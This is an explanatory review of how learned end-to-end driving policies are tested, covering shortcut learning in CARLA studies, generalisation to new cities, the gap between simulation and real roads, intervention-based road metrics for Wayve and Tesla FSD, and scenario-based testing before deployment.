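Shortcut learning occurs when a network learns to rely on a feature that accompanies the correct action in its training data but is not the reason for it. If every construction site in the data has cones, the network can learn to change lanes when it detects cones, without learning to avoid whatever blocks the lane. This shortcut works on every test that includes the cones.

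Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, found a shortcut in how policies follow a route. Many CARLA policies receive target points, which in this study lay in the centre of the lane, about 30 m apart on average. These policies completed most of their routes, even though they learned from fixed recordings, often without recovery data, and would therefore be expected to drift off the road.

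To find out why, the researchers trained two versions of TransFuser, one with target points and one with turn commands. They tested both in two new towns, on routes of about 1.5 km, and averaged the results over three training seeds, each tested three times.

| Route information | Route completed | Driving score | Departures from the route per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn commands | 56% | 32 | 0.86 |
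| Turn commands, with shifted training views | 54% | 35 | 0.99 |
| Target points | 84% | 39 | 0.00 |

Jaeger and colleagues then forced the car out of its lane. The version with target points planned a path towards the nearest one, even though this situation was unlike its training data. The expert always drove through the target points, so the network had learned to steer towards them. Steering towards each nearby point brought the car back to the centre of the lane and corrected accumulated drift.

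This shortcut is useful when the next point is close, but when the point lies beyond a bend, steering straight towards it takes the car across the corner and into the opposing lane. The researchers reduced the problem by replacing the part of the network that averaged features over the whole scene and so lost information about where things were. The new version completed 93% of the route, and collisions with static objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding views from shifted cameras to the training data reduced them to 0.10.

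Target points also make a new town more familiar, because they give the policy part of the lane's geometry, which has to come from a map. A high completion rate there therefore doesn't prove that the policy can find the lane from its sensors alone. The policies in the original CoRL2017 test received only turn commands.

### Changing the inputs of PlanT 2.0

In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) used a planner that takes a list of objects and a simple road map as input. They could move, rotate or delete an object and see how the planned path changed. Edits like moving a traffic cone are difficult to make in a camera image.

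When a construction site was moved from the car's lane to the opposite lane or the roadside, the planner still steered as if the site were in its way. When the car was moved closer to the obstacle, the planner didn't make the lane change steeper, and the path led to a collision. The expert in its training data had always changed lanes in much the same way, so the data contained few alternatives.

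Another shortcut involved the car's own orientation. The expert steers out of its lane to pass an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is free. The researchers rotated the car while oncoming traffic was still blocking the way. The planned speed rose abruptly at about 10 to 15 degrees of rotation, apparently because the planner had learned that a car pointing out of its lane is clear to go.

Because CARLA's scenarios are fixed, the planner could also react to events before they happened. In one scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the planner's car. The planner slowed down in response to the arrangement of parked vehicles, before the other car moved. But the simulator times the event according to the speed of the planner's car, so braking early also delayed the other car. Once the distance fell below six metres, the planner returned to normal driving at 36 km/h and could hit the other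 car as it pulled out. The training data contained no example of the other car starting so late.

Most of these experiments examined the planner's paths without letting it continue driving. The Fail2Drive results later confirmed the planner's sensitivity to cones in closed-loop driving. Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge that some of the shortcuts may be specific to CARLA or to this planner, but they expect most to affect camera-based policies too, because the causes lie in the training data and the expert.

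In the same study, PlanT 2.0's normalised driving score on the long Town 13 routes fell from 28.6 to 13.4 when the training data excluded that town. Route completion fell less, from 90.6% to 83.4%, so most of the loss came from additional infractions. TransFuser++'s normalised score fell from 4.94 to 2.12 in the same comparison, a loss that was not visible in its ordinary driving score.

Unfamiliarity with the town may not explain the whole difference for PlanT 2.0, because removing Town 13 also made the training data less varied. Nearly 40% of the original data came from that town, and the researchers replaced it with repeats of the remaining examples.

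### Do simulated oddities matter?

Failures on Fail2Drive may be weak evidence about real driving, because CARLA's images are only partly realistic and few drivers will ever encounter a crocodile or a wall with a picture of a road on it. Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that their results transfer to real roads. They argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary for robustness on the road, but not sufficient. They also point out that paired routes measure a relative loss, which depends less on realism than an absolute score does, and that testing dangerous situations on real roads is often infeasible.

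Much of this reply is convincing, because badly parked cars, incomplete roadworks and pedestrians in the lane are ordinary hazards. The CARLA-trained policies had also learned from CARLA's images, so a lack of realism can't explain why they completed the familiar route but failed on the changed version.

However, a policy trained on real footage could drive well on real roads but fail in CARLA because rendered images are new to it, so robustness in CARLA is not "necessary" as a general rule. CARLA's standard scenarios also include few types of obstacle, and training on more varied data might prevent some of the shortcuts.

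The average fall of 22.8% also depends on the mix of scenarios, which were chosen for variety and not weighted by how often they occur on real roads. A test with more scenarios involving irrelevant objects and fewer involving blocked roads would have produced a smaller fall, so the figure doesn't predict how much success rates would drop in a new city.

### New cities in real recordings

Other tests avoid CARLA's artificial images by using recordings of real streets. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested policies on HUGSIM, the simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes, and developed a method for improving existing policies. Their simulator renders what the cameras would have recorded if the car had taken other paths. One network learns from these data to correct the original policy's path, and another learns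 to predict how well each corrected path will turn out. During the test, the system considers 20 candidate paths and follows the one predicted to turn out best.

The researchers used 70 Singapore scenes from the method's training data, 70 Boston scenes outside that data, and 10 scenes with vehicles added to challenge the policy. The table gives the HD-Score, which runs from 0 to 100.

| Policy | Training scenes, Singapore | New scenes, Boston | Challenging scenes |
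|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 19.4 | 22.2 | 4.5 |
| VAD | 31.9 | 29.3 | 16.0 |
| LTF | 46.7 | 41.9 | 24.2 |
| Diffusion policy trained on the generated data | 45.1 | 35.1 | 13.1 |
| UniAD, adapted | 66.4 | 60.9 | 70.4 |
| VAD, adapted | 67.0 | 61.2 | 74.7 |
| LTF, adapted | 60.0 | 57.0 | 56.3 |

The adapted policies lost between 5% and 9% of their score in Boston, while the diffusion policy, trained on the same generated data, lost 22%. In the challenging scenes, the original policies did much worse than in Boston, but two of the adapted ones did better. There were only ten such scenes, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference.

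The Boston column isn't a reliable test of how the original policies drive in a new city. UniAD and VAD had probably trained on other nuScenes drives in Boston, since the usual training data include both cities. The Boston and Singapore scenes may also differ in difficulty, because they aren't matched in pairs like the routes in Fail2Drive, and even UniAD scored higher in Boston than in Singapore.

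The method also relies heavily on route information. When Lin and colleagues removed the route-following part of the prediction from a version without the path-correcting network, the share of the route completed in Boston fell from 91.1% to 6.9%.

UniAD's score can also change with the test settings. *LaWanle* (2026) reports that UniAD stalled in 11 of 24 HUGSIM episodes when it used the part of its network that processes the car's own motion, but that using the same part on AlpaSim raised its score from 0.119 to 0.213. Such a change can easily exceed the three-point difference between the two cities in Lin and colleagues' table.

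A stricter test leaves an entire city out of the training data. *CityGen* (2026) proposes a benchmark that uses all the Singapore scenes in nuScenes for training and all the Boston ones for testing. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains SparseDrive, another end-to-end policy, only on Boston data and compares its planned paths with recorded driving in three Singapore districts. The last two columns show the results when the system adjusts itself during the test.

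| Place | Path error | Planned paths with a collision | Path error, adjusted | Collisions, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% | – | – |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% | 0.90 m | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% | 0.98 m | 0.06% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% | 1.25 m | 0.47% |

The path error was 74% to 116% higher in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left instead of the right. The Holland Village district had about five times as many collisions as Queenstown. The adjustment removed 10% to 36% of the increase in path error.

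Part of this increase may come from an unusually good result in Boston, where the policy may have benefited from memorised streets. These are also open-loop results, so they don't show how many drives would fail.

Absolute errors can't be compared between papers either. *RoCA* (2025), which also transfers SparseDrive from Boston to Singapore, reports an error of 0.544 m without its method and 0.492 m with it. Both are lower than the error the other paper reports in Boston.

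Driving policies can adapt to a new city without human driving data from that city. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses a reward function to adapt policies from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh. The adapted policies did substantially better than the originals in both cities.

### New cameras on the same road

A policy can also fail on a familiar street if the cameras are different. *DriveE2E* examined how well a perception network performs when the images change between simulated and real, and it attributes the drop in performance more to the sensor data than to the surroundings. Lenses, resolution, image compression and frame rate can all differ. The same problem occurs between real cars with different sensors, even at the same intersection.

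Simulators also allow paired tests of cameras. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026) renders each CARLA scene with different camera arrangements, keeping the map, weather and traffic the same. It measures perception, so the size of the effect on driving remains unknown. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) describes a closed-loop version, in which a policy repeats the same routes with the camera, the lidar or both degraded.

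*Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) reports that in an earlier CARLA study by Stelzer and colleagues, policies drove worse when the sensor arrangement differed between training and testing. Training with several arrangements made the policies more robust.

Camera positions can also distort comparisons between benchmarks. HUGSIM can render views from a policy's training camera positions. *LaWanle* reports that AlpaSim uses fixed sets of cameras, which can be up to about 2 m from those positions. Software can rotate the resulting views, but a low AlpaSim score may still partly reflect the cameras rather than the streets.

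## Does success in simulation carry over to real roads?

Unlike the two routes in a Fail2Drive pair, which differ in one respect, a simulator and a real road differ in almost every respect, from the images a policy receives to the vehicle that carries out its commands. Researchers call this difference the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the gap and describes two ways it can mislead testers. A simulator that is easier than the road hides failures and creates false confidence. A simulator can also produce failures that don't occur on the road, and engineers then waste time on faults of the simulator.

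### Where simulator and road differ

The most obvious difference between simulation and real roads is the images. In *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (2018), Müller, Koltun and colleagues trained networks to mark which pixels in an image show road. The score measures how well the marked area overlaps with the correct one, with 100 being perfect. A network trained on CARLA images scored 97.5 on other CARLA images but only 56.7 on photographs of real streets. A network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of real photographs from dozens of cities, scored 87.4 on the photographs and 92.2 in CARLA. The real test set had only 36 images, but the first network's drop of about 40 points is too large to attribute to that.

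Real sensors are also noisier. When Codevilla and colleagues moved their 2017 method to a small robotic truck, they left out the speed input because the truck's speed estimates were too unreliable.

The same throttle value moves a heavy car, a light car and a simulated car differently, so a policy that outputs steering and throttle has partly learned how one vehicle responds. If it outputs waypoints instead, engineers can tune the controller that follows them for each vehicle.

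The delay between a camera taking an image and the wheels turning is easy to overlook, but a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 m in 0.2 seconds. If the simulator stops its clock while the policy computes, the test contains no such delay. Codevilla and colleagues sent the human driver's commands through the truck's onboard computer during recording, so the training data contained about the same delay as the test on the truck.

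Other road users are probably the hardest part of real driving to simulate. Simulated vehicles follow a program or repeat a recording, while real drivers decide whether to slow down and let someone in.

Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test into six components: the scenario, the other road users, perception, localisation, the vehicle's physical response, and the computer with its driving software. Each can be real or simulated. For example, a real car can drive around an empty track while its software reacts to virtual traffic. Their 2025 paper, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compares four such set-ups, from pure software to fully real driving, using a small vehicle driven indoors and its digital copy. Comparing set-ups in this way can help testers find which component causes a difference.

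Only 61 of 235 studies reported measurements from more than one of four areas: sensor images, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that measures only how realistic simulated images are can't show whether their remaining differences from real images change how the car drives.

### Early trials with a small truck

Codevilla and colleagues tested their method outside the simulator on a truck one fifth the size of a real one. They trained new networks for it on two hours of remote-controlled driving in a residential area, so the trial did not test whether a policy trained in CARLA would transfer to the truck. The route had 14 intersections, and an operator gave the turn commands. Most of the training data came from sunny weather, but the tests took place under overcast skies.

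| Version of the policy | CARLA success, Town 1 | CARLA success, Town 2 | Turns missed by the truck | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command selects a branch | 88% | 64% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Command as an extra input | 78% | 52% | 11.1% | 2.33 |
| Branched, without recovery data | 56% | 22% | 24.4% | 8.67 |
| Branched, without image augmentation | 80% | 0% | 73% | 39 |

The truck results are averages over three runs, except in the last row. The researchers ran that version only once, to avoid breaking the truck.

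The four versions ranked in the same order on the truck as in Town 2, the new town. Results in Town 1 predicted performance on the truck less well, because the version without augmentation came second in Town 1 but failed almost completely on the truck. With only four versions, a random order would match one time in 24.

The 0% also depends on the counting rules. A missed turn counted only if the truck missed it again on a second attempt. The researchers took over after a second miss, a collision, or more than five seconds off the road, so a truck that returned to the road sooner needed no intervention.

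Müller and colleagues transferred a policy that had learned to drive only in CARLA, from 28 hours on roads without traffic. To make the transfer easier, they placed the policy between a perception network and a conventional controller. The network, trained on Cityscapes, reduced each camera image to a map of road and not-road. The policy used this map to choose two waypoints, 5 m and 20 m ahead, and the controller steered towards them. The policy had trained on the imperfect maps that the network produced in CARLA, so it had already encountered perception errors.

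In the first test on a similar truck, the vehicle started from 11 places and had to reach the end of the street, 10 to 50 m away. The system completed nine of the 11 trials (82%), and all 11 when its training included image augmentation. Policies that received the camera image directly completed at most three.

This 100% covers at most 550 m of driving, and 11 successes in 11 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%. The increase from nine successes to 11 could easily be chance. The increase from three to 11 is much harder to explain by chance, so the trial is good evidence that the modular design helped. Among the policies that used the image directly, simulation results were a poor guide to real performance. Training in varied weather had helped in CARLA's new weather, but a version trained without it did best on the truck. The researchers suggest that chance and sunny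 weather during some trials may explain this.

The augmented system then drove three longer routes, 2.8 km in total. It missed four of 23 turns at the first attempt but made all four at the second. It had one severe infraction, in which two wheels went over the curb and the truck got stuck, so a person had to step in. It had ten mild ones, such as scraping the curb, from which it recovered by itself. That is about one infraction every 250 m. The system could not recognise traffic lights, signs or lane markings.

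Both trials used real cameras on real streets, but Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that success on a scaled-down vehicle doesn't by itself show that a system will also succeed on a full-size one.

### The same policy in simulation and on the road

To measure directly how well simulation results match real driving, testers need to run the same policy in both under the same conditions. *DriveE2E*, which recreates real intersections in CARLA, explains why it does not make this comparison. Traffic at a real intersection never repeats itself, and staging it would put other people at risk. The policy would also have to run on a car's computer with guaranteed response times, work with different sensors and connect to real controls.

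Testers can avoid the first problem by driving on the road first and then reconstructing the drive in simulation. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used an internal simulator to do this, comparing 138 drives through intersections and 75 along curvy roads with simulations of the same scenes under the same policy. The correlation between road and simulation exceeded 0.9 for the distance to the nearest vehicle and for the average distance from the lane centre.

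They use this correlation to save road tests. Let F̄ be the average result of n real drives, Ḡ the average of their simulated copies, and Ḡ′ the average of k further simulations. The improved estimate of real performance is

μ̂ = F̄ + β(Ḡ′ − Ḡ),

where β is a weight calculated from the paired drives. If the n real scenes happened to be easier than usual, their simulated copies will also look easier than the k additional ones, and the formula corrects for it. With the best β, the variance of the estimate is

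1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)

times the variance of the real average alone, where ρ is the correlation. For the nearest-vehicle distance at intersections, ρ was 0.995 and k was 781, and the variance fell by 83%. Without simulation, the same precision would have required 807 real drives instead of 138.

For this to work, the simulator's results have to correlate with real ones, but they don't have to be accurate. If the simulator overstated every distance by one metre, the error would cancel out in Ḡ′ − Ḡ. Correlation isn't guaranteed, though. In the same paper, a four-legged robot's errors in following speed commands had a correlation of only 0.07 between simulation and reality, and the simulations hardly helped.

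Part of the correlation above 0.9 probably comes from the scenes themselves. On a crowded street, other vehicles are close in both the recording and its reconstruction, whatever the policy does. The result also concerns averages. Luo and colleagues state that their method doesn't cover rare, severe failures, which need separate tests. They also state that real test data often contain more difficult situations than normal driving does.

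For a benchmark, it matters more whether simulation ranks policies correctly. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares six versions of Xiaomi's driving policy in real vehicles and in a simulator based on a learned model of traffic. The versions ranked in the same order in both settings for the two faults the paper gives as examples, dangerous lane changes and late braking. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because a better simulation score went with fewer faults on the road.

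With six versions, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. Both results only just pass, and the true correlations could be much weaker. The developer also produced the figures itself, and all six versions come from one company, so they may resemble each other more than policies on a public leaderboard do.

Realistic images don't guarantee realistic results. Lin and colleagues found very similar open-loop errors for three policies in their comparison and concluded that their simulator reconstructs scenes faithfully. But when UniAD drove by itself in the reconstructed scenes, its path error differed from the open-loop result, and planning more often did not necessarily remove the difference.

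*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) compares three policies for openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The policy that learned only from recordings had the smallest error on recorded data (0.361, against 0.369 and 0.394) but failed in closed-loop simulation. The other two, which had learned by driving in simulators, passed. The developers released both to ordinary users and collected usage data from 500 of them over about two months. Both policies were usable on the road. The developers did not road-test the policy that failed in simulation, so it is unknown whether it would have failed there too. Usage data also depend on how willing people are to correct the system.

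A policy already used on real roads can also be tested in simulation. *Lao Siji* (2026) runs the released openpilot model with unchanged weights on benchmarks including AlpaSim and HUGSIM. The set-up differs slightly from the one drivers use. The model has no route input, so the researchers feed it the benchmark's navigation command through the signal that normally tells it the driver wants to turn.

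These studies suggest that good simulators can reproduce average behaviour and, less certainly, the ranking of closely related policies. None of them compares a policy's success rate in a CARLA town with its success rate on real streets, so they provide no way to convert one rate into the other.

### How testers count results on the road

On public roads, a person usually supervises the system and takes over when necessary, so testers rarely report a success rate. Instead, they report the average distance driven per intervention, or disengagement, which is any moment when the system stops driving.

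The success rate on real roads depends on how success is defined. In December 2024, the investor and former autonomous-vehicle executive Alex Roy drove 2,833 miles across the United States with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a system that requires the driver to stay attentive. Roy divides his log by cause in *We Set The First Tesla FSD Cannonball Run Record*, and it supports several success rates.

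| What counts | Number | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| Every disengagement | 32 | 89 |
| All except those for charging | 11 | 258 |
| Only those the driver made for safety | 7 | 405 |

Someone also has to decide when to intervene. Codevilla and colleagues fixed most of their rules in advance, including the limit of five seconds off the road. Roy's team intervened only for critical safety problems or major navigation errors, which leaves more to judgement. He writes that some developers have made their systems look better by encouraging test drivers not to intervene. A record attempt gives even a careful driver a reason to avoid intervening.

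An intervention doesn't prove that the system made a mistake, because a cautious driver may take over before anything has gone wrong. Nobody then knows what would have happened without the intervention. Testers can rebuild the scene in simulation and let the policy continue, but the answer then depends on the simulator again.

Mistakes also occur without interventions. Roy counted three navigation errors, but his team intervened in only two. In Müller and colleagues' long test, 10 of 11 infractions needed no intervention. A car can drive too close to a cyclist, block an intersection or run a red light on an empty street before the supervisor reacts, so no intervention is counted. Other drivers may also prevent a crash by braking. Someone has to review the recordings after the drive to find such errors.

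The choice of route matters as much as the method of counting. A hundred miles of motorway may contain no intersections, while Codevilla and colleagues' truck met 14 on a course it drove in just over two minutes. Testers who plan the route themselves can also avoid places or weather where they expect trouble. A rate per mile is therefore hard to interpret without information on the types of road and how the routes were chosen.

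### Wayve's drives in new cities

Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end driving systems, makes the most ambitious public claim about driving in unfamiliar places. Its *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that one model drove in 90 cities in Europe, North America and Asia within 90 days, without retraining, detailed maps or region-specific rules. The tests covered more than 10,000 hours of supervised driving, half of it in dense urban areas.

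Wayve reports that 62% of the 90 cities (about 56) were new to its test fleet, 47% (about 42) had only sparse data from carmakers or other partners, and 14% (about 13) had no earlier data at all. Only the last group was unseen in the strict sense used for CARLA's Town 2, meaning that no training data came from the place.

Later descriptions are less precise. Wayve's 2026 funding announcement, published by the investor OTPP, says that the company drove "zero-shot" in more than 500 cities, which it defines as driving without fine-tuning for each city beforehand. A model can meet that definition even if its training data include the city. City AM's *Wayve* reports that the company ran the same tests without first collecting local data, but Wayve's own figures don't support that wording for the first 90 cities.

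An earlier result suggests that local data help. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that Wayve first tested a model in the United States without American data, and that the model matched its British performance after training on 500 hours of American driving collected over eight weeks. UKTN's *Wayve's AI driving model successfully adapts to US behaviours* (2025) also reports the 500 hours. That is little data for a new country with traffic on the other side of the road. But if the model needed this data to reach its British level, it presumably drove less well without it.

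There is still a strong case for such trials. Thirteen cities without earlier data are a much better sample than CoRL2017's single new town, and they include real pedestrians, real weather and local driving habits that nobody had to design for a simulator. A model can't have memorised streets that are missing from its data. Using the same weights everywhere also rules out tuning for each test, which had raised scores in CARLA. Roy similarly argues for cross-country drives, because a system meant to work everywhere needs tests across continents, and videos from one neighbourhood prove little.

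However, the number of cities doesn't measure how well the car drove, because a car with a trained supervisor ready to take over can get through every city no matter how often it needs help. Wayve's account doesn't include the number of interventions, so readers can't tell whether the model drove worse in the 13 new cities than in London, or by how much.

In *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*, Dickmann (2025), an engineering consultant outside Wayve, writes that a December morning in a Wayve development car turned his scepticism into cautious optimism. His impression is useful because he knows the field, but it comes from one ride. Leonberg is also next to Stuttgart, one of the four places where Wayve's own fleets collect training data, so the ride did not test generalisation to a new city.

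### Long drives without interventions

Tesla owners have reported several very long drives using Full Self-Driving (FSD) without interventions. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) describes David Moss's drive of more than 2,700 miles from California to South Carolina, which took two days and 20 hours. The company calls it one of the first verified coast-to-coast drives without an intervention, but doesn't say who verified it and publishes no driving logs with the statement.

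The trip was part of a longer series. Teslarati reported that, according to a community database, Moss had used FSD for all of his last 10,638.8 miles, and that his current software had been installed 12 days earlier. Covering that distance with the current version would have required almost 890 miles a day, so the series almost certainly combines several versions. By July 2026 he claimed 20,000 miles. SlashGear's *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* explains that Tesla's streak counter records the distance driven without the driver touching the brakes or steering wheel. By that description, pressing the accelerator to get a hesitant car moving would not end the streak.

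Roy's team completed its own drive from Los Angeles to New York in January 2026. Hurd (2026), in *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York*, reports 3,081 miles without an intervention, partly through snow. The system disengaged once, when Roy accidentally touched the wheel. Not counting this as a software fault is reasonable, but it means that the figure of zero interventions depends on a judgement about which ones matter.

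The same drive shows how the goal can change people's behavior. The team left a member behind at a rest stop in Pennsylvania and made a 90-minute detour to collect him without switching the system off. On an ordinary trip, someone would probably have taken the wheel. Two cameras recorded the whole drive, which is better documentation than most such claims have, but the team made the recordings and did the counting itself.

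These drives are real progress if the reports are accurate. Roy's drive with older software, 13 months earlier, needed seven safety interventions. The comparison is rough because the two trips also differed in route and weather, though the snow would, if anything, have made the later trip harder.

These drives are much weaker evidence of how often the system fails for a typical owner, because people publicise the best results. Suppose FSD needed an intervention every 1,000 miles on average, at a constant rate. About 6.5% of 2,732-mile drives would still need none, so if 50 owners tried, about three would succeed. The others would have little reason to announce their attempts. CleanTechnica (2026) likewise called Moss's drive a milestone but warned that interventions are normally far more frequent and that so few supervised miles allow no conclusion about safety. Even 20,000 miles is only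 about 4% of the distance human drivers cover on average between reported crashes.

Evidence from Tesla's robotaxi trials supports the same conclusion, although it concerns older software. In July 2025, Elias Martinez, the host of the community tracker, argued that the service's first month in Austin explained why it had not expanded (Hetzner, 2025, *‘Elon is gambling’*). The article also cites a car that drove towards an oncoming train as a reason people still had to supervise.

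### What outsiders would need to check the claims

The most useful evidence for a claim about new cities is a comparison with cities where the system's fleet has already driven. If Wayve published the distance driven, the number of interventions and the amount of training data for each city, outsiders could compare the 13 cities without earlier data with the roughly 34 where its fleet had already driven. They would need separate figures for motorways, main roads and dense streets, because otherwise a city with more motorway would look easier to drive in. A relative fall in performance calculated this way would correspond to the one that Fail2Drive measures in simulation.

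The company also needs to publish rules for the count before the drives, stating when supervisors must take over and which interventions it will leave out. Choosing starting points and destinations at random would prevent it from picking favourable routes. The list should include every drive that began, with its software version, because a clean trip is weaker evidence if it came after 40 abandoned attempts.

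Outsiders would need the recordings to find the errors that no supervisor corrected. A company could let an independent group choose a few hundred hours of video at random, without releasing all 10,000, and count collisions, red lights, dangerous gaps and wrong turns by the group's own rules. If the group found few errors in the hours without interventions, the intervention rate would be a much better measure of how the car drives. Tesla owners could do something similar by registering a long drive in advance and handing over the complete video, whatever happens on the way.

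## How are learned driving systems tested before deployment?

In Wayve's city trials and the long Tesla drives, a person in the car could take over. Before removing that person, a company has to find dangerous faults, and no single kind of test finds all of them. Developers usually start with recordings and simulation, continue on test tracks and supervised drives, and then release a few vehicles under close monitoring. They repeat at least the early stages for each new version of the software.

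### Deciding where the system may drive

Developers first define the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed for. A taxi service might choose the streets of one city with speed limits up to 50 km/h and exclude snow. Its testers would then have to cover cyclists, parked vans and rain at night, but could leave out motorways and icy mountain roads.

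A narrow domain reduces the amount of testing, but only if the car can detect when it is about to leave that domain, such as when fog becomes too thick during a drive. At Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, the system can then prompt a human driver to take over. At Level 4, it has to bring the car to a safe state by itself, for example by pulling over. Testers therefore also need scenarios at the edge of the domain.

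A condition can be inside the domain but missing from the training data. For example, the training data for several policies in Fail2Drive included no cars parked at odd angles.

### One pedestrian and thousands of test cases

Developers create dangerous situations for testing because encountering them by chance would require driving far too many miles. ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, describes this scenario-based approach. Testers identify factors that could cause harm, derive critical scenarios from them, and check whether the system handles these scenarios without unreasonable risk.

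A scenario starts as a description in words, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". Testers choose its parameters and give each a range. The car might drive at 20 to 50 km/h, and the pedestrian might appear 10 to 30 m ahead and walk at 3 to 10 km/h. Other parameters could be the pedestrian's height, the light and the grip of the road. Choosing one value for each parameter gives a test case that a simulator can run. With five values for each of these six parameters, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 cases.

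Testers can choose cases in proportion to how often they occur in real traffic, which helps them estimate how often the car would crash. Or they can search for cases near the boundary between stopping in time and hitting a pedestrian, which reveals faults faster but doesn't give a crash rate.

The pass criterion can't simply be "no collision", because no car at 50 km/h can stop for someone who appears five metres ahead. Regulators often compare the system with a competent and careful human driver instead. Suppose this reference driver takes a time t to react and then brakes with a constant deceleration a. At speed v, the car needs a distance of

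s = v · t + v² / (2a)

to stop. If the pedestrian appears at a shorter distance d and stays in the car's path, the speed at impact is

√(v² − 2a(d − v · t)),

as long as the driver has had time to start braking. The table assumes a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and a deceleration of 7.6 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

| Car's speed | Stopping distance | Impact speed, pedestrian 10 m ahead | 15 m ahead | 20 m ahead |
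|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 10.8 m | 13 km/h | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 40 km/h | 16.5 m | 36 km/h | 17 km/h | Stops in time |
| 50 km/h | 23.1 m | 50 km/h | 40 km/h | 25 km/h |

One possible rule requires the automated car to stop whenever the reference driver would, and otherwise to hit the pedestrian no faster than that driver would. A car that drives past the van at 50 km/h and hits a pedestrian 15 m ahead at 35 km/h passes if the reference driver only reacts to the pedestrian. It could fail if the reference driver also anticipates one, because a careful driver might have slowed to 30 km/h before reaching the van and stopped with four metres to spare.

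Regulators have not settled on one method. In May 2026, the UK proposed explaining in UN guidance that manufacturers may use either a reference driver or an approach based on the car's behaviour, according to the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues papers on vehicle regulation. A behaviour-based criterion could require the car to slow down wherever a parked vehicle blocks its view.

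Testers should also run every case without the pedestrian. Otherwise, a car that brakes hard beside every parked van would get a perfect score, even though the driver behind might run into it.

### Recordings and simulation

Developers can search their recordings for moments when someone stepped into the road and run new software on them. This replay shows when the software first detects the pedestrian and whether it plans to brake. At 50 km/h and ten frames per second, a car travels just over four metres further if the software detects the pedestrian three frames later. Replay uses real sensor data and is fast enough to repeat after every change. But it is an open-loop test, so if the recorded driver braked, the later frames come from a car that is already slowing down.

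In closed-loop simulation, the car continues at the speed its software chooses, and testers can run all 15,625 cases without endangering anyone. They might find that the car fails only when it is dusk, the pedestrian is short and the car is travelling faster than 40 km/h. They can then examine similar cases more closely and run them again after correcting the problem.

Learned systems can pick up shortcuts from a fixed catalogue of scenarios. PlanT 2.0 had learned to slow down for an arrangement of parked vehicles that always preceded a hazard in CARLA. A policy trained on many simulated vans with pedestrians behind them could learn a similar shortcut. Keeping some scenarios from the training team helps to detect this. If the simulated pedestrian always crosses at a constant speed, the test also provides no evidence of what the car does when someone freezes or runs back.

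### Real computers and silent driving

In some tests, called hardware-in-the-loop tests, engineers connect the car's own computer to the simulator. The simulator sends images at the rate of a real camera without waiting for the computer's output, so slow computation delays the braking. Under the braking assumptions above, a car at 50 km/h stops before reaching a pedestrian 20 m ahead if the total delay is 0.3 seconds, but hits the pedestrian at 14 km/h if the delay is 0.6 seconds. These tests still use simulated images, and often simulated brakes.

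Developers can also run new software in shadow mode while a person drives the car. The software receives live sensor data and plans what it would do, but it doesn't control the car. This is particularly useful for finding unnecessary braking. If 1,000 cars each pass 200 parked vans a day, a false alarm that occurs once in 100,000 passes would appear about twice a day. Disagreements between the software and the driver can also reveal situations missing from the developers' catalogue.

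When the software and the human driver disagree in shadow mode, the disagreement doesn't show which of them was right. Shadow mode is also open-loop, like replay, because the software doesn't control the car. If the driver slows before every van, the software is never tested on handling the consequences of approaching one too fast.

### Tracks, public roads and limited release

On a closed track, testers can use a low moving platform to pull a soft dummy out from behind a real van. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, runs a similar test with a child dummy and parked cars. Because the sensors, brakes and tyres are real, track tests are a good way to check the stopping distances predicted in simulation. But each run takes time to set up, and even if the runs are independent, twenty without a collision can't exclude a failure rate of about 14% at 95% confidence. The dummy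 also doesn't look at the car or hesitate, as a real pedestrian might, and a track has less visual clutter than a shopping street.

Tests on public roads with a safety driver involve real pedestrians, but testers can't ask one to step out in front of the car. If someone does, the safety driver should brake, often before testers can see what the software would have done. Road tests are more useful for measuring how the car handles events that happen thousands of times, such as its speed and distance when it passes a parked van. They also reveal situations missing from the test catalogue.

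The first release without safety drivers usually covers a small area with few vehicles. The developer expands the service if results are good, and should decide beforehand which events would stop expansion. Serious crashes are too rare to serve as the only warning, so the developer also has to monitor near misses and risky behaviour.

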